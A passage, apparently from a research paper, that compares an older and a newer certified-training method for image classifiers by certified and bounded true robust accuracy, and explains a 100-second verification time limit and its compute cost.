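The newer method's advantage depends on the accuracy level, and picking a winner for each column would hide this. At a natural accuracy of about 81%, the newer method certifies 63.1% of the images and the older one 60.7%, a difference much larger than the variation between seeds. At the highest certified accuracies, the two methods are practically tied.

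Because of the timeouts, either method could have the higher true robust accuracy. For the middle configurations, true robust accuracy is between 62.9% and 67.6% for the older method and between 63.1% and 68.9% for the newer one.

The 100-second limit keeps the test's running time manageable. At the speed Kaulen and colleagues measured for MTL-IBP, verifying 18 networks would take about 16 days on one GPU, compared with more than three months with a 1,000-second limit. Existing proofs and counterexamples remain valid, so anyone who later has a stronger verifier can download the weights and run it only on the images that timed out, about 5% of the total.
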